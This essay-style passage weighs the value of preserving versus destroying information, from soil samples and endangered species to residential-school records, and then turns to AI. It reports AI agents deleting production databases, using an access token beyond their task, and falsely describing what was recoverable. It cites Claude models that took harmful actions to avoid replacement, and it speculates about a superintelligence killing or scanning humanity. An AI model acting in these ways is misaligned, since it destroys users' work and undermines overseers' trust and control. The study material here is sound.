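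For example, suppose a university has a freezer full of old soil samples. In each of the next two decades, the freezer space would be worth $60,000 for other work, while the samples would be worth $10,000 for teaching. There is a 20% chance that ten years from now a new method will make the samples worth $400,000 in the second decade. The table gives the value of each choice in thousands of dollars.

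| Choice | First decade | Second decade if the method works (20%) | Second decade if it fails (80%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep for both decades | 10 | 400 | 10 | 98 |
| Keep, then decide | 10 | 400 | 60 | 138 |

If the university has to commit today, it should destroy the samples, because that has the higher expected value (120 versus 98). If it can decide again in ten years, it should wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better commitment today. Here the difference is $18,000.

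Waiting helps only if the university will know more in ten years. If it would still be guessing about the method then, its best option after waiting would be to keep the samples, for a total of 98, so it should destroy them now. It should also destroy them now if the chance of success is below about 15%.

The OECD warns against adding quasi-option value to a calculation as a separate benefit, because comparing all three rows of such a table already counts it. There is little evidence of its size in practice. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

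Waiting is not always best, even when people will learn something. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds widely but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. For example, a hospital that needs freezer space for vaccines this winter would gain little from a large benefit in ten years.

### Species as libraries

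Often there is too little money to keep everything, even for a while. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a way to choose. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, pictured each species as a library whose books are its genes. Closely related species own many of the same books. Noah's ark is too small for all the libraries, and taking one aboard improves its chance of surviving. Each library gets a score:

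*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

Here *D* is the library's distinctiveness, *U* is its direct value to people, Δ*P* is the increase in its chance of survival if it is protected, and *C* is the cost of protecting it. Noah takes the library with the highest score first and continues down the list until the money runs out.

A library's distinctiveness depends on how likely the libraries that share its books are to survive. Suppose libraries A and B share 900 books, and each also has 100 of its own. Without help, A has a 90% chance of surviving and B has a 30% chance. A's survival always saves its own 100 books, but it saves the shared 900 only if B is lost, which has a 70% chance. A's distinctiveness is therefore 100 + 0.7 × 900 = 730. B's is 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 190, because A has only a 10% chance of being lost. Library C has 500 books that exist nowhere else, so its distinctiveness is 500. Readers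 are also fond of B and value it as much as 300 extra books.

| Library | Distinctiveness | Direct value | Gain in survival chance | Cost ($ million) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 730 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 36.5 |
| B | 190 | 300 | 0.20 | 2 | 49 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 100 |

With $3 million, Noah should save C and B. If nobody were fond of B, its score would fall to 19 and A would rank above it. The scores are approximate because protecting B also lowers A's distinctiveness from 730 to 550.

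Weitzman's model can favor spending on a species that is already likely to survive. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the example of two species with survival chances of 99% and 1%. If the same amount would add one percentage point to either, the money should go to the first. The genes they share will probably survive in the first species anyway, so helping the second mostly protects its unique genes.

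Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, had already found this pattern in data on the world's 15 crane species. He combined genetic distances with experts' rough estimates of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. The two African crowned cranes are closely related to each other but very distant from the rest. The black crowned crane had a 19% chance of dying out and the grey had a 6% chance. Shifting one percentage point of survival probability from the black to the grey would raise expected diversity. The chance of both surviving would fall from 76.14% to 76%, but the chance of losing both, and with them a whole lineage, would fall from 1.14% to 1%.

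This result assumes that a percentage point of survival costs the same for every species, but it usually costs more for a species that is already safe. Weitzman had no firm data on costs, but he also calculated what a proportional cut in each species' risk would be worth. If the same money could cut any crane's risk of extinction by a tenth, the black crowned crane would be about twice as good an investment as the grey. The Siberian crane, with a 35% risk and no close relatives, would come first. The sandhill crane, with a 1% risk, would drop from second place to second from last.

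Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, report that the rule has changed how New Zealand spends conservation money. They think it suits a gene bank or a zoo better than a wild ecosystem, where species depend on one another. Suppose each percentage point added to a prey animal's chance of survival adds half a point to its predator's, while each point added to the predator's takes 0.2 points from the prey's. If protecting either species costs the same and gives it the same direct boost, their formula favors the prey unless the predator is worth more than 2.4 times as much. *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem* goes further and proposes that conservation should aim for a working ecosystem instead of a collection of charismatic and distinct species.

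An exact calculation can't simply replace the rule. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (Schestag, 2025) proved that finding the best plan is computationally hard, even when every project costs the same. Conservationists already use simpler rankings based on similar ideas. One of these, from *The EDGE2 protocol* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023), combines a species' evolutionary distinctness with its risk of extinction. According to *Global conservation status of the jawed vertebrate Tree of Life*, the same approach underlies some of the indicators in the current global agreement on biodiversity.

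Actual spending follows other priorities. *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, by Moore, Stokes and colleagues, examines what US federal and state agencies spent on individual endangered species between 1993 and 2016. Chinook salmon and steelhead trout received about 32% of the total. Both are valuable to fisheries, and Weitzman's rule would count that value under *U*. The typical listed vertebrate received roughly ten times as much as the typical plant or invertebrate.

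### Discounting for recovery

A loss matters less if somebody may later undo it. Let *V* be the value of the thing, *f* the share of that value that the surviving traces could restore, *C* the cost of restoring it, and *r* the chance that somebody will do so. Ignoring what people miss in the meantime, the expected loss is

*V* − *r*(*fV* − *C*)

Suppose a species is worth $100 million to people, and scientists could use frozen tissue to restore 80% of that value for $20 million. If there is a 30% chance that they will, the expected loss from extinction is 100 − 0.3 × (80 − 20), or $82 million, which is 18% less than if recovery were impossible.

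The discount depends on what survives. Brookings' *Wanted* points out that extinction is final for a species whose DNA nobody has sequenced. Collecting samples before an unavoidable loss is therefore a cheap way to raise *f*. In 1992 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested freezing a large random sample of threatened species without stopping to classify them. Sayre, in *The Alexandrian Library of Life*, warns that policymakers may stop protecting habitats if they believe that such collections make extinction reversible. That belief is mistaken when *f* is well below 1, which can be true even with a complete genome, because a genome leaves out learned behavior and most of the variation within a species.

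A future superintelligence could not rebuild everything that is lost, though people sometimes excuse a destructive act by saying that it will. It might raise *r* almost to 1 and reduce *C* almost to 0, but *f* depends on the surviving traces, and no amount of intelligence can add information to those. In the best case the expected loss is *V*(1 − *f*), which is the full value if no trace remains. There may be traces that nobody suspects, as there were of the dinosaurs' colors, but a 5% chance of finding one that would restore half the value reduces the expected loss by only 2.5%.

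A superintelligence could still make a plausible substitute. That would be good enough for people who only want something that does the same job, such as a plant that prevents erosion, but not for anyone who wants to know what a lost language was like.

The prospect of superintelligence strengthens the case for keeping things, because later readers with better methods can learn more from an intact original, which raises *V*. The people who cut open the Herculaneum scrolls in the eighteenth century could not have known that someone would one day read one without unrolling it. If they had expected far more capable readers, they would have had more reason to leave the scrolls alone.

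### Reasons to destroy

Some records can hurt people for as long as they exist. For more than a century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools, where many suffered abuse. Survivors could later claim compensation by describing the abuse at confidential hearings. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *IAP/ADR Records* says the files contain each claimant's name, everything the claimant said at the hearing and the compensation amount. Under Supreme Court rulings, if a survivor does nothing, their file will stay confidential and be destroyed on September 19, 2027. Survivors can also ask for a copy or have their files preserved for history and research.

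Kathleen Keating, who presided over more than 500 of the hearings, defends destruction as the default in *Survivors can choose keep or destroy residential school adjudication records* and says everyone who spoke to her would want it. But the files may hold information that other people need. In May 2021, a First Nation in British Columbia announced that radar had found what it believed were 215 unmarked graves at a former school. CTV News' *Calls for residential school abuse records to be re-examined for names* quotes Kimberly Murray, a former director of Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, who wanted "one last look" at the files for evidence about burials.

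Quasi-option value is a reason to wait here, since the files may prove useful in ways nobody has thought of. But waiting has drawbacks that were absent from the freezer example. A leak could expose survivors, many of whom spoke only because they expected privacy. If the government broke its promise of privacy, witnesses in later inquiries might refuse to testify, and what they know would never be recorded. A search for burials before the deadline, with the survivors' consent, would preserve some of what the families of missing children need. The default also applies to survivors who don't know they have a choice. The national center told the Senate of Canada that it had been working hard to inform them.

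European law gives people a right, often called the right to be forgotten, to have organizations erase their personal data. It applies, for example, when an organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The law makes exceptions, including one for archives kept in the public interest.

People may also want to destroy something because it is dangerous. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. Scientists have already published the virus's genome, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by mail. Destroying the stocks would remove the risk of a leak from those two laboratories, but it would not stop somebody from making the virus again. A high chance of recovery therefore reduces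 the benefit of destroying something dangerous.

When records are destroyed, the reason is usually the cost of storing them. The US National Archives permanently keeps only about 1% to 3% of federal records. Storing a box forever at $100 a year costs the equivalent of $4,000 today, if future costs are discounted at 2.5% a year. An archive might do more good by spending that $4,000 on a second copy of something irreplaceable.

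A community may also want to destroy information about itself, such as a recording of a ceremony that outsiders were never supposed to hear. Sealing the recording or returning it to the community often resolves the objection and lets later members make a different choice. But archives get hacked, and governments change their rules. People who never agreed to the recording have little reason to accept those risks for the benefit of researchers.

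### Later generations

If one generation destroys something for good, every later generation has to live without it and had no say, whereas keeping it would have left them the choice. Added up over all those generations, a modest yearly loss can look enormous. If an archive is worth $1 million a year to the people who use it, destroying it would cost $10 billion over 10,000 years, which would justify almost any storage bill.

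Economists usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At 2.5% a year, the rate Weitzman used for the cranes, the same $1 million a year is worth only $40 million today, even if it continues forever. At that rate, a single benefit of $1 billion a thousand years from now is worth about 2 cents today, while at 1% it is worth about $48,000. The choice of rate can therefore determine the answer regardless of what the archive contains.

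Some discounting is reasonable because later generations may be richer or may never exist. Counting people for less merely because they are born later is much harder to justify. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Biodiversity* (1988), the economist Michael Hanemann discusses arguments by Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin against using market interest rates for public decisions. One is that people may want everyone to make a sacrifice for the future that none of them would make alone, and market rates reflect only what they do alone. Information may also become more valuable as methods for reading it improve. If the archive's annual value grew by 2% a year, the archive would be worth about $200 million at a 2.5% discount rate, instead of $40 million with no growth.

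The $10 billion figure also assumes that the archive would otherwise last for 10,000 years. If it has a 1% chance of perishing each year, it will last 100 years on average, so destroying it now is a loss of about $100 million even with no discounting. For the same reason, caring more about the distant future can strengthen the case for protecting what is safer. Weitzman found that a lower discount rate did this for the safer crowned crane, because the endangered one was less likely to survive for later generations.

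### Whether information has value in itself

Information matters because somebody might use it, but some philosophers think it also has value in itself. Luciano Floridi argues that everything that exists deserves some respect as an information object. He considers this respect minimal and thinks that other considerations can override it, so his view allows someone to delete a blurred photograph. An archive should weigh even this small value against the cost of storage and the other things it could keep in the same space. The argument that keeping is always the safer choice would work only if keeping were free and harmless.

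It is less clear what would have this value. By Shannon's measure, a terabyte of recorded coin tosses contains more information than a terabyte of letters, because much of the text in letters is predictable from the rest. If information in this sense were valuable in itself, a library could do good by replacing its digital books with random digits. Letters are worth keeping because, unlike the coin tosses, they are evidence about other things, such as people and events.

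The feeling that it is wrong to destroy a library, even when nobody is left to miss the books, is probably a response to their beauty, or to the work of the people who wrote them, more than to the information they contain. Suppose the last person alive knows that no other mind will ever exist, and burns down a great library before dying. Many people feel this would be wrong, which seems to support Floridi's side. But the feeling mostly goes away if the person instead destroys a disk of random digits containing just as many bits.

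In most real decisions, somebody might one day use the information, so people on both sides of this dispute have similar reasons to keep it. They disagree about information that nobody could ever use, such as a message encrypted with a one-time pad after every copy of the key is lost. Someone who values information only for its uses can delete the message without regret. Floridi would need a reason to delete it, though the cost of disk space might be enough.

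## How AI systems treat actions that destroy information

AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, now make many decisions about what to delete. An agent that has to free disk space must decide which files matter, whether copies exist and whether to ask someone first. Since 2025 several agents have decided badly, and some of the people affected have published accounts of what happened.

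### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed.

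In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake and tried to delete them with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud services according to a file listing what exists. The file was out of date, so the command also removed the production database and its automatic snapshots. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says that Amazon, which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours after Grigorev paid for faster support. The restored data came from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Grigorev has since added more backups, daily restore tests, and protection against deletion, which safeguard the data but don't change the agent.

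In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with far broader permissions than the task needed, and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held both the live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything, but it later restored the data and widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion.

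Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the agent's instructions failed to stop it in all three cases, and that the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Extra copies don't protect data from a command that can delete them all, so the backups on PocketOS's deleted volume were no help.

Other reports describe AI systems causing data loss. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of work, and its *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the lost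 files included a year of lecture notes.

### Do agents notice that an act is irreversible?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined users' reports of AI agents damaging their files. Deletion was involved in 39% of the reports. Where a report mentioned the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%. Such reports cannot be used to estimate how often agents destroy data, because people don't report the sessions that go well.

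Kaya and colleagues measured how often AI agents destroy data by giving six small open models ordinary-sounding tasks on nine kinds of database, without mentioning the hazards. One task asked the agent to tidy up by removing everything the application did not use, which included a full backup of the orders. In the databases' standard setup, agents permanently destroyed protected records in up to 15% of trials, depending on the database. They destroyed none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, because it takes a snapshot by default before emptying or dropping a table. The rate varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

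In more than half of the trials with a loss (215 of 392), only the backup copy was lost. The application keeps running after an agent removes a backup, so the owner finds out only if the original fails later. In at least 20% of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

These were small models. Larger ones are often more careful, but size does not seem to solve the problem. Kaya and colleagues cite *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in which every model had a harmful-action rate above 54%, and the rate differed little between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Flash escalated from archiving certain items to a sweeping deletion. The model carried out the deletion and presented it as a success, without asking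 whether the user meant it.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found no sign that AI agents check more carefully before repeating an action they cannot undo, such as sending an email, than before repeating an edit they can undo. The test made requests fail without showing the agent whether they had gone through. The four models repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

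One reason may be that models can work out the consequences of an action but don't do so without a reminder. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) describes a puzzle in which an agent reads records and may then travel back in time once. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change. Four of the five models read the wrong record in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. For three of those four, a one-sentence warning in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating the warning at every record removed most of them. The fourth, the older GPT-4o-mini, did not improve.

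Safeguards outside the model can also reduce destructive actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work when users falsely accuse them of mistakes. Without any safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 did this about 42% of the time. When the surrounding software blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, the rate fell to about 12%. The agents still often confessed to mistakes they had not made, but they destroyed less work as a result.

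OpenAI has trained its models to avoid destructive actions since at least early 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.83 on a test of avoiding overwriting users' data, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The card also describes a session inside OpenAI in which a user had authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and removed files. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost.

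OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the earlier model, Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy telling them when to stop and ask, the rate was 0.0% for Sol, Astra and two smaller models. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

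Anthropic's models have improved too, but some results depend heavily on how a session starts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions 25.0% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time. When testers wrote the first part of the model's work for it, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time. Anthropic says that a still later model, Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. A reminder can help a model that has not noticed the problem, but it may help less when the model has apparently noticed and acted anyway.

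### Copies, permissions and undo

Copying data before deleting it often costs less than having an AI agent ask the owner for confirmation. If one in 200 of an agent's deletions were a mistake that cost the owner $2,000, copies that made every mistake reversible would save an average of $10 per deletion, while storing 100 gigabytes in the cloud for a month costs about $2. This works only if the delete command can't reach the copy and the owner discovers the mistake within the month. Keeping a copy also defeats the purpose when someone wants to delete private data.

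When people have to approve everything an AI agent does, they stop reading what they approve. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting agents' tools into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for actions that cannot be undone, such as disclosing a secret. They replayed 2,158 recorded sessions to see when a rule based on these classes would have required approval. It would have caught all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before anything was written. But in 1,209 harmless sessions, the class-based rule would have required approval 1,904 times, about as often as the simpler rule.

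They also show that whether a command is reversible depends on the circumstances as much as on the command itself. A file can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded its earlier state in full, the person responsible has the power to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Even then, restoring it can destroy something else. In their tests, putting back a saved copy also erased edits that a colleague had made after the agent's. A program that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to settle.

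### Penalties for closing off options

Before language models could act as agents, researchers had proposed a more general solution, which was to penalize an AI for closing off possibilities instead of listing everything it should leave alone.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability. It compares the state of the world after the agent acts with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The penalty is the share of all possible states that someone could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach:

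penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible states *s*, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if *s* can be reached from *x* and 0 if not. In the full version, states that take longer to reach count for less. The baseline matters because many irreversible things, such as people eating food, happen whether or not the agent acts. An agent that had to keep every state reachable would try to prevent them.

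If a robot is penalized for differences from what would have happened had it done nothing from the start, it can have a reason to undo its own work. In one example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because the vase is already safe.

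Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed this remedy as part of attainable utility preservation, which they published in 2019. Their method gives the agent some auxiliary goals and calculates how well it could achieve each one after acting, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(act) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i*. Because the penalty covers gains as well as losses, it discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need, such as PocketOS's access token.

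Suppose an agent has to free space on an archive's server. It can delete either a cache of thumbnail images, which the server can rebuild, or the only recordings of a language's last speaker. The recordings take up more space, so deleting them earns 1.2 points instead of 1.0. The cache and the recordings can each exist or not, which gives four possible states. All four remain reachable if the agent deletes the cache, but deleting the recordings makes the two states that include them unreachable. For the second method, suppose the auxiliary goals are displaying thumbnails and transcribing the recordings, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the cache delays the thumbnails, which lowers the value of the display goal to 0.9. Deleting the recordings lowers the value of the transcription goal to 0.

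| | Delete the cache | Delete the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Points for freeing space | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with that penalty | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Attainable utility penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Score with that penalty | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both methods make the agent choose the cache, but this choice depends on how heavily the designer weights the penalty. If the relative reachability penalty were weighted only 0.3 times as heavily, the agent would delete the recordings instead, for a score of 1.05.

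Whether these measures register a loss also depends on what the designer thought to represent. Suppose the description of the world only records whether the server has speech in this language. The agent could delete the originals and fill the folder with synthetic speech, and relative reachability would register no loss. Attainable utility would register none either if the only auxiliary goal concerning the recordings were to play visitors a sample. If the originals had a lullaby in the background that exists nowhere else, both measures would miss its loss because nobody had listed it.

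The difficulty remains even with a more detailed description. Relative reachability depends on whether any sequence of actions leads to a given state. A disk can hold any pattern of bits, so some sequence of keystrokes would recreate the lost recordings exactly, and the state counts as reachable even though nobody knows which keys to press. Attainable utility has a similar gap, because a goal precise enough to reward those exact recordings would have to contain a copy of them. To detect this kind of loss, a penalty would have to measure the mutual information between the remaining traces and the original. Somebody would still have to specify which information mattered, because otherwise the agent would protect random digits as carefully as speech.

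Later work made the methods more practical. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game full of fragile patterns, and found that one randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. The same year Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for staying able to do tasks it might receive later. A game has a fixed set of rules and states, but nobody can list the states of a company's computers. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent, but their own system relies on people to label each tool.

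### What developers ask of their models

Developers mostly use written instructions to keep AI systems from destroying information. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints one coding agent's instructions, which tell it to consider the "reversibility and blast radius" of its actions. The agent may edit local files and run tests freely, but it must ask before deleting files, dropping database tables or overwriting unsaved work. It must also not use a destructive action as a shortcut around an obstacle. The stated reason is that losing work can do far more harm than pausing to ask.

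The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's general rules for its models, warns that a user who says "clean up my desktop" does not want the assistant to delete all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The model should identify which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, ask when appropriate, and control side effects. OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, in which a model avoids a clear task by asking for permission.

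Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, which the company calls a constitution. Its first priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asked Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action.

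The rules are very similar, and an agent that followed them would not have deleted PocketOS's database. But the model must still judge whether an action is destructive, which is often what it got wrong. The agent in Grigorev's case, for example, had classed what it was deleting as duplicates. The snapshots, delayed deletions and restricted permissions are more reliable because they work regardless of the agent's judgment.

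### Keeping retired models

AI companies also decide whether to destroy their own models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

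Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. In tests, some Claude models facing replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes a less final retirement will make this less likely. Some users value a particular model's character. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Most speculatively, the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

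The third reason to keep a retired model's weights is their quasi-option value, like that of the soil samples in the freezer, and storing them costs little. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running an old model for the public costs far more, which is why Anthropic retires models. If a company lost the weights but kept the training data and code, it could probably train a similar model, but tiny differences in the computation would give it different weights. Researchers who wanted to know why the original had behaved oddly on some occasion would have to study the new model instead.

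A model's weights do not record everything about how it was used, such as the instructions and tools it was given. Anthropic therefore also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter after it expressed a wish to share its reflections. Haggstrom notes in *On model weight preservation* that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the original promise but wanted the company to do more. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and if the company went bankrupt, its creditors might not keep the weights.

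### Would a powerful AI keep humanity for its information?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would preserve humanity for similar reasons, even if it did not care about us. Elon Musk gave a version of this argument when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He said an AI whose main aim was to understand the universe would want humanity to continue, because the universe is more interesting with people in it.

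There is a good case for at least part of this. Humanity may be the only technological civilization that such an AI ever observes directly. An AI that expected to exist for millions of years could not list all the questions it might later have about how evolved minds behave, or about the history that produced the AI itself. Sparing us would also use few resources on a cosmic scale, since the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

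Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, responded in a 2024 essay to the argument that sparing people would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources. He calculated that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, but a billionaire does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Even a small sacrifice needs a reason. The information argument is meant to provide one, so its strength depends on whether the AI needs living people to get the information.

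An AI that was curious about typical human behavior would, for many purposes, need only relatively few people. A random sample of about 10,000 is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of humanity would accept a given bargain. The AI would learn very little more from the remaining eight billion. It would also already have most of what people have written, since developers train language models on it.

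An AI that wanted all the information in human brains could store a record of it without keeping the people alive. Suppose it used about 5 bits to record the strength of each of a brain's 100 trillion synapses and 36 bits to identify which of 86 billion neurons the synapse leads to. The record would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits per person, or 3.4 × 10²⁵ bits for everyone alive. At two bits per base pair, without error correction, all of it would fit in about 18 kilograms of DNA, whereas keeping eight billion people alive takes a planet. Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, has acknowledged that an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who would pay for them. He doesn't consider this much of a reprieve for the people scanned.

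Being a source of information can be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI that runs detailed simulations of human minds to learn about human psychology. The AI might experiment on these simulations, which could be conscious, and destroy them once it had learned what it wanted, much as scientists do with laboratory rats.

The best argument for keeping people alive as well as recording them is that a record may leave out something its maker did not know was important. A brain scan that recorded the wrong features, for example, would be useless. A careful AI might therefore keep the original people until it had checked the copies, and keep some of them longer in case it thought of a better way to read them, but it would have little reason to let them live as they wished. The information argument offers most living people very little protection,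 though I think it makes an AI with other aims somewhat more likely to keep a record of humanity, and perhaps a small population.

### Why the record has to come first

The argument also assumes that the AI would make its record before people died. If it killed everyone first, it could work out what they had been like only from the surviving traces. Even the woman with the letters, diaries and ten friends left less than a tenth of what she remembered, and if everyone died together there would be no friends to ask.

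Brain preservation has to start within minutes of death, so waiting for better technology would not help. A machine that could preserve one brain every five minutes could preserve 288 a day. Preserving 8.3 billion people in a year would take about 79,000 of these machines running continuously, all built before the killing began. That may be easy for a superintelligence already in control, but it would be much harder during a sudden attack or a war, when stopping to scan people could give them time to resist.

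An AI might also destroy the information by mistake. The agents that deleted live databases acted on wrong beliefs about what they were deleting or what they could restore. They showed no obvious indifference to the data, and some apologized for losing it. A more capable AI should make fewer such errors, but it could still make the same one with people if it overestimated its ability to reconstruct them from their letters, and no backup would exist outside its reach.
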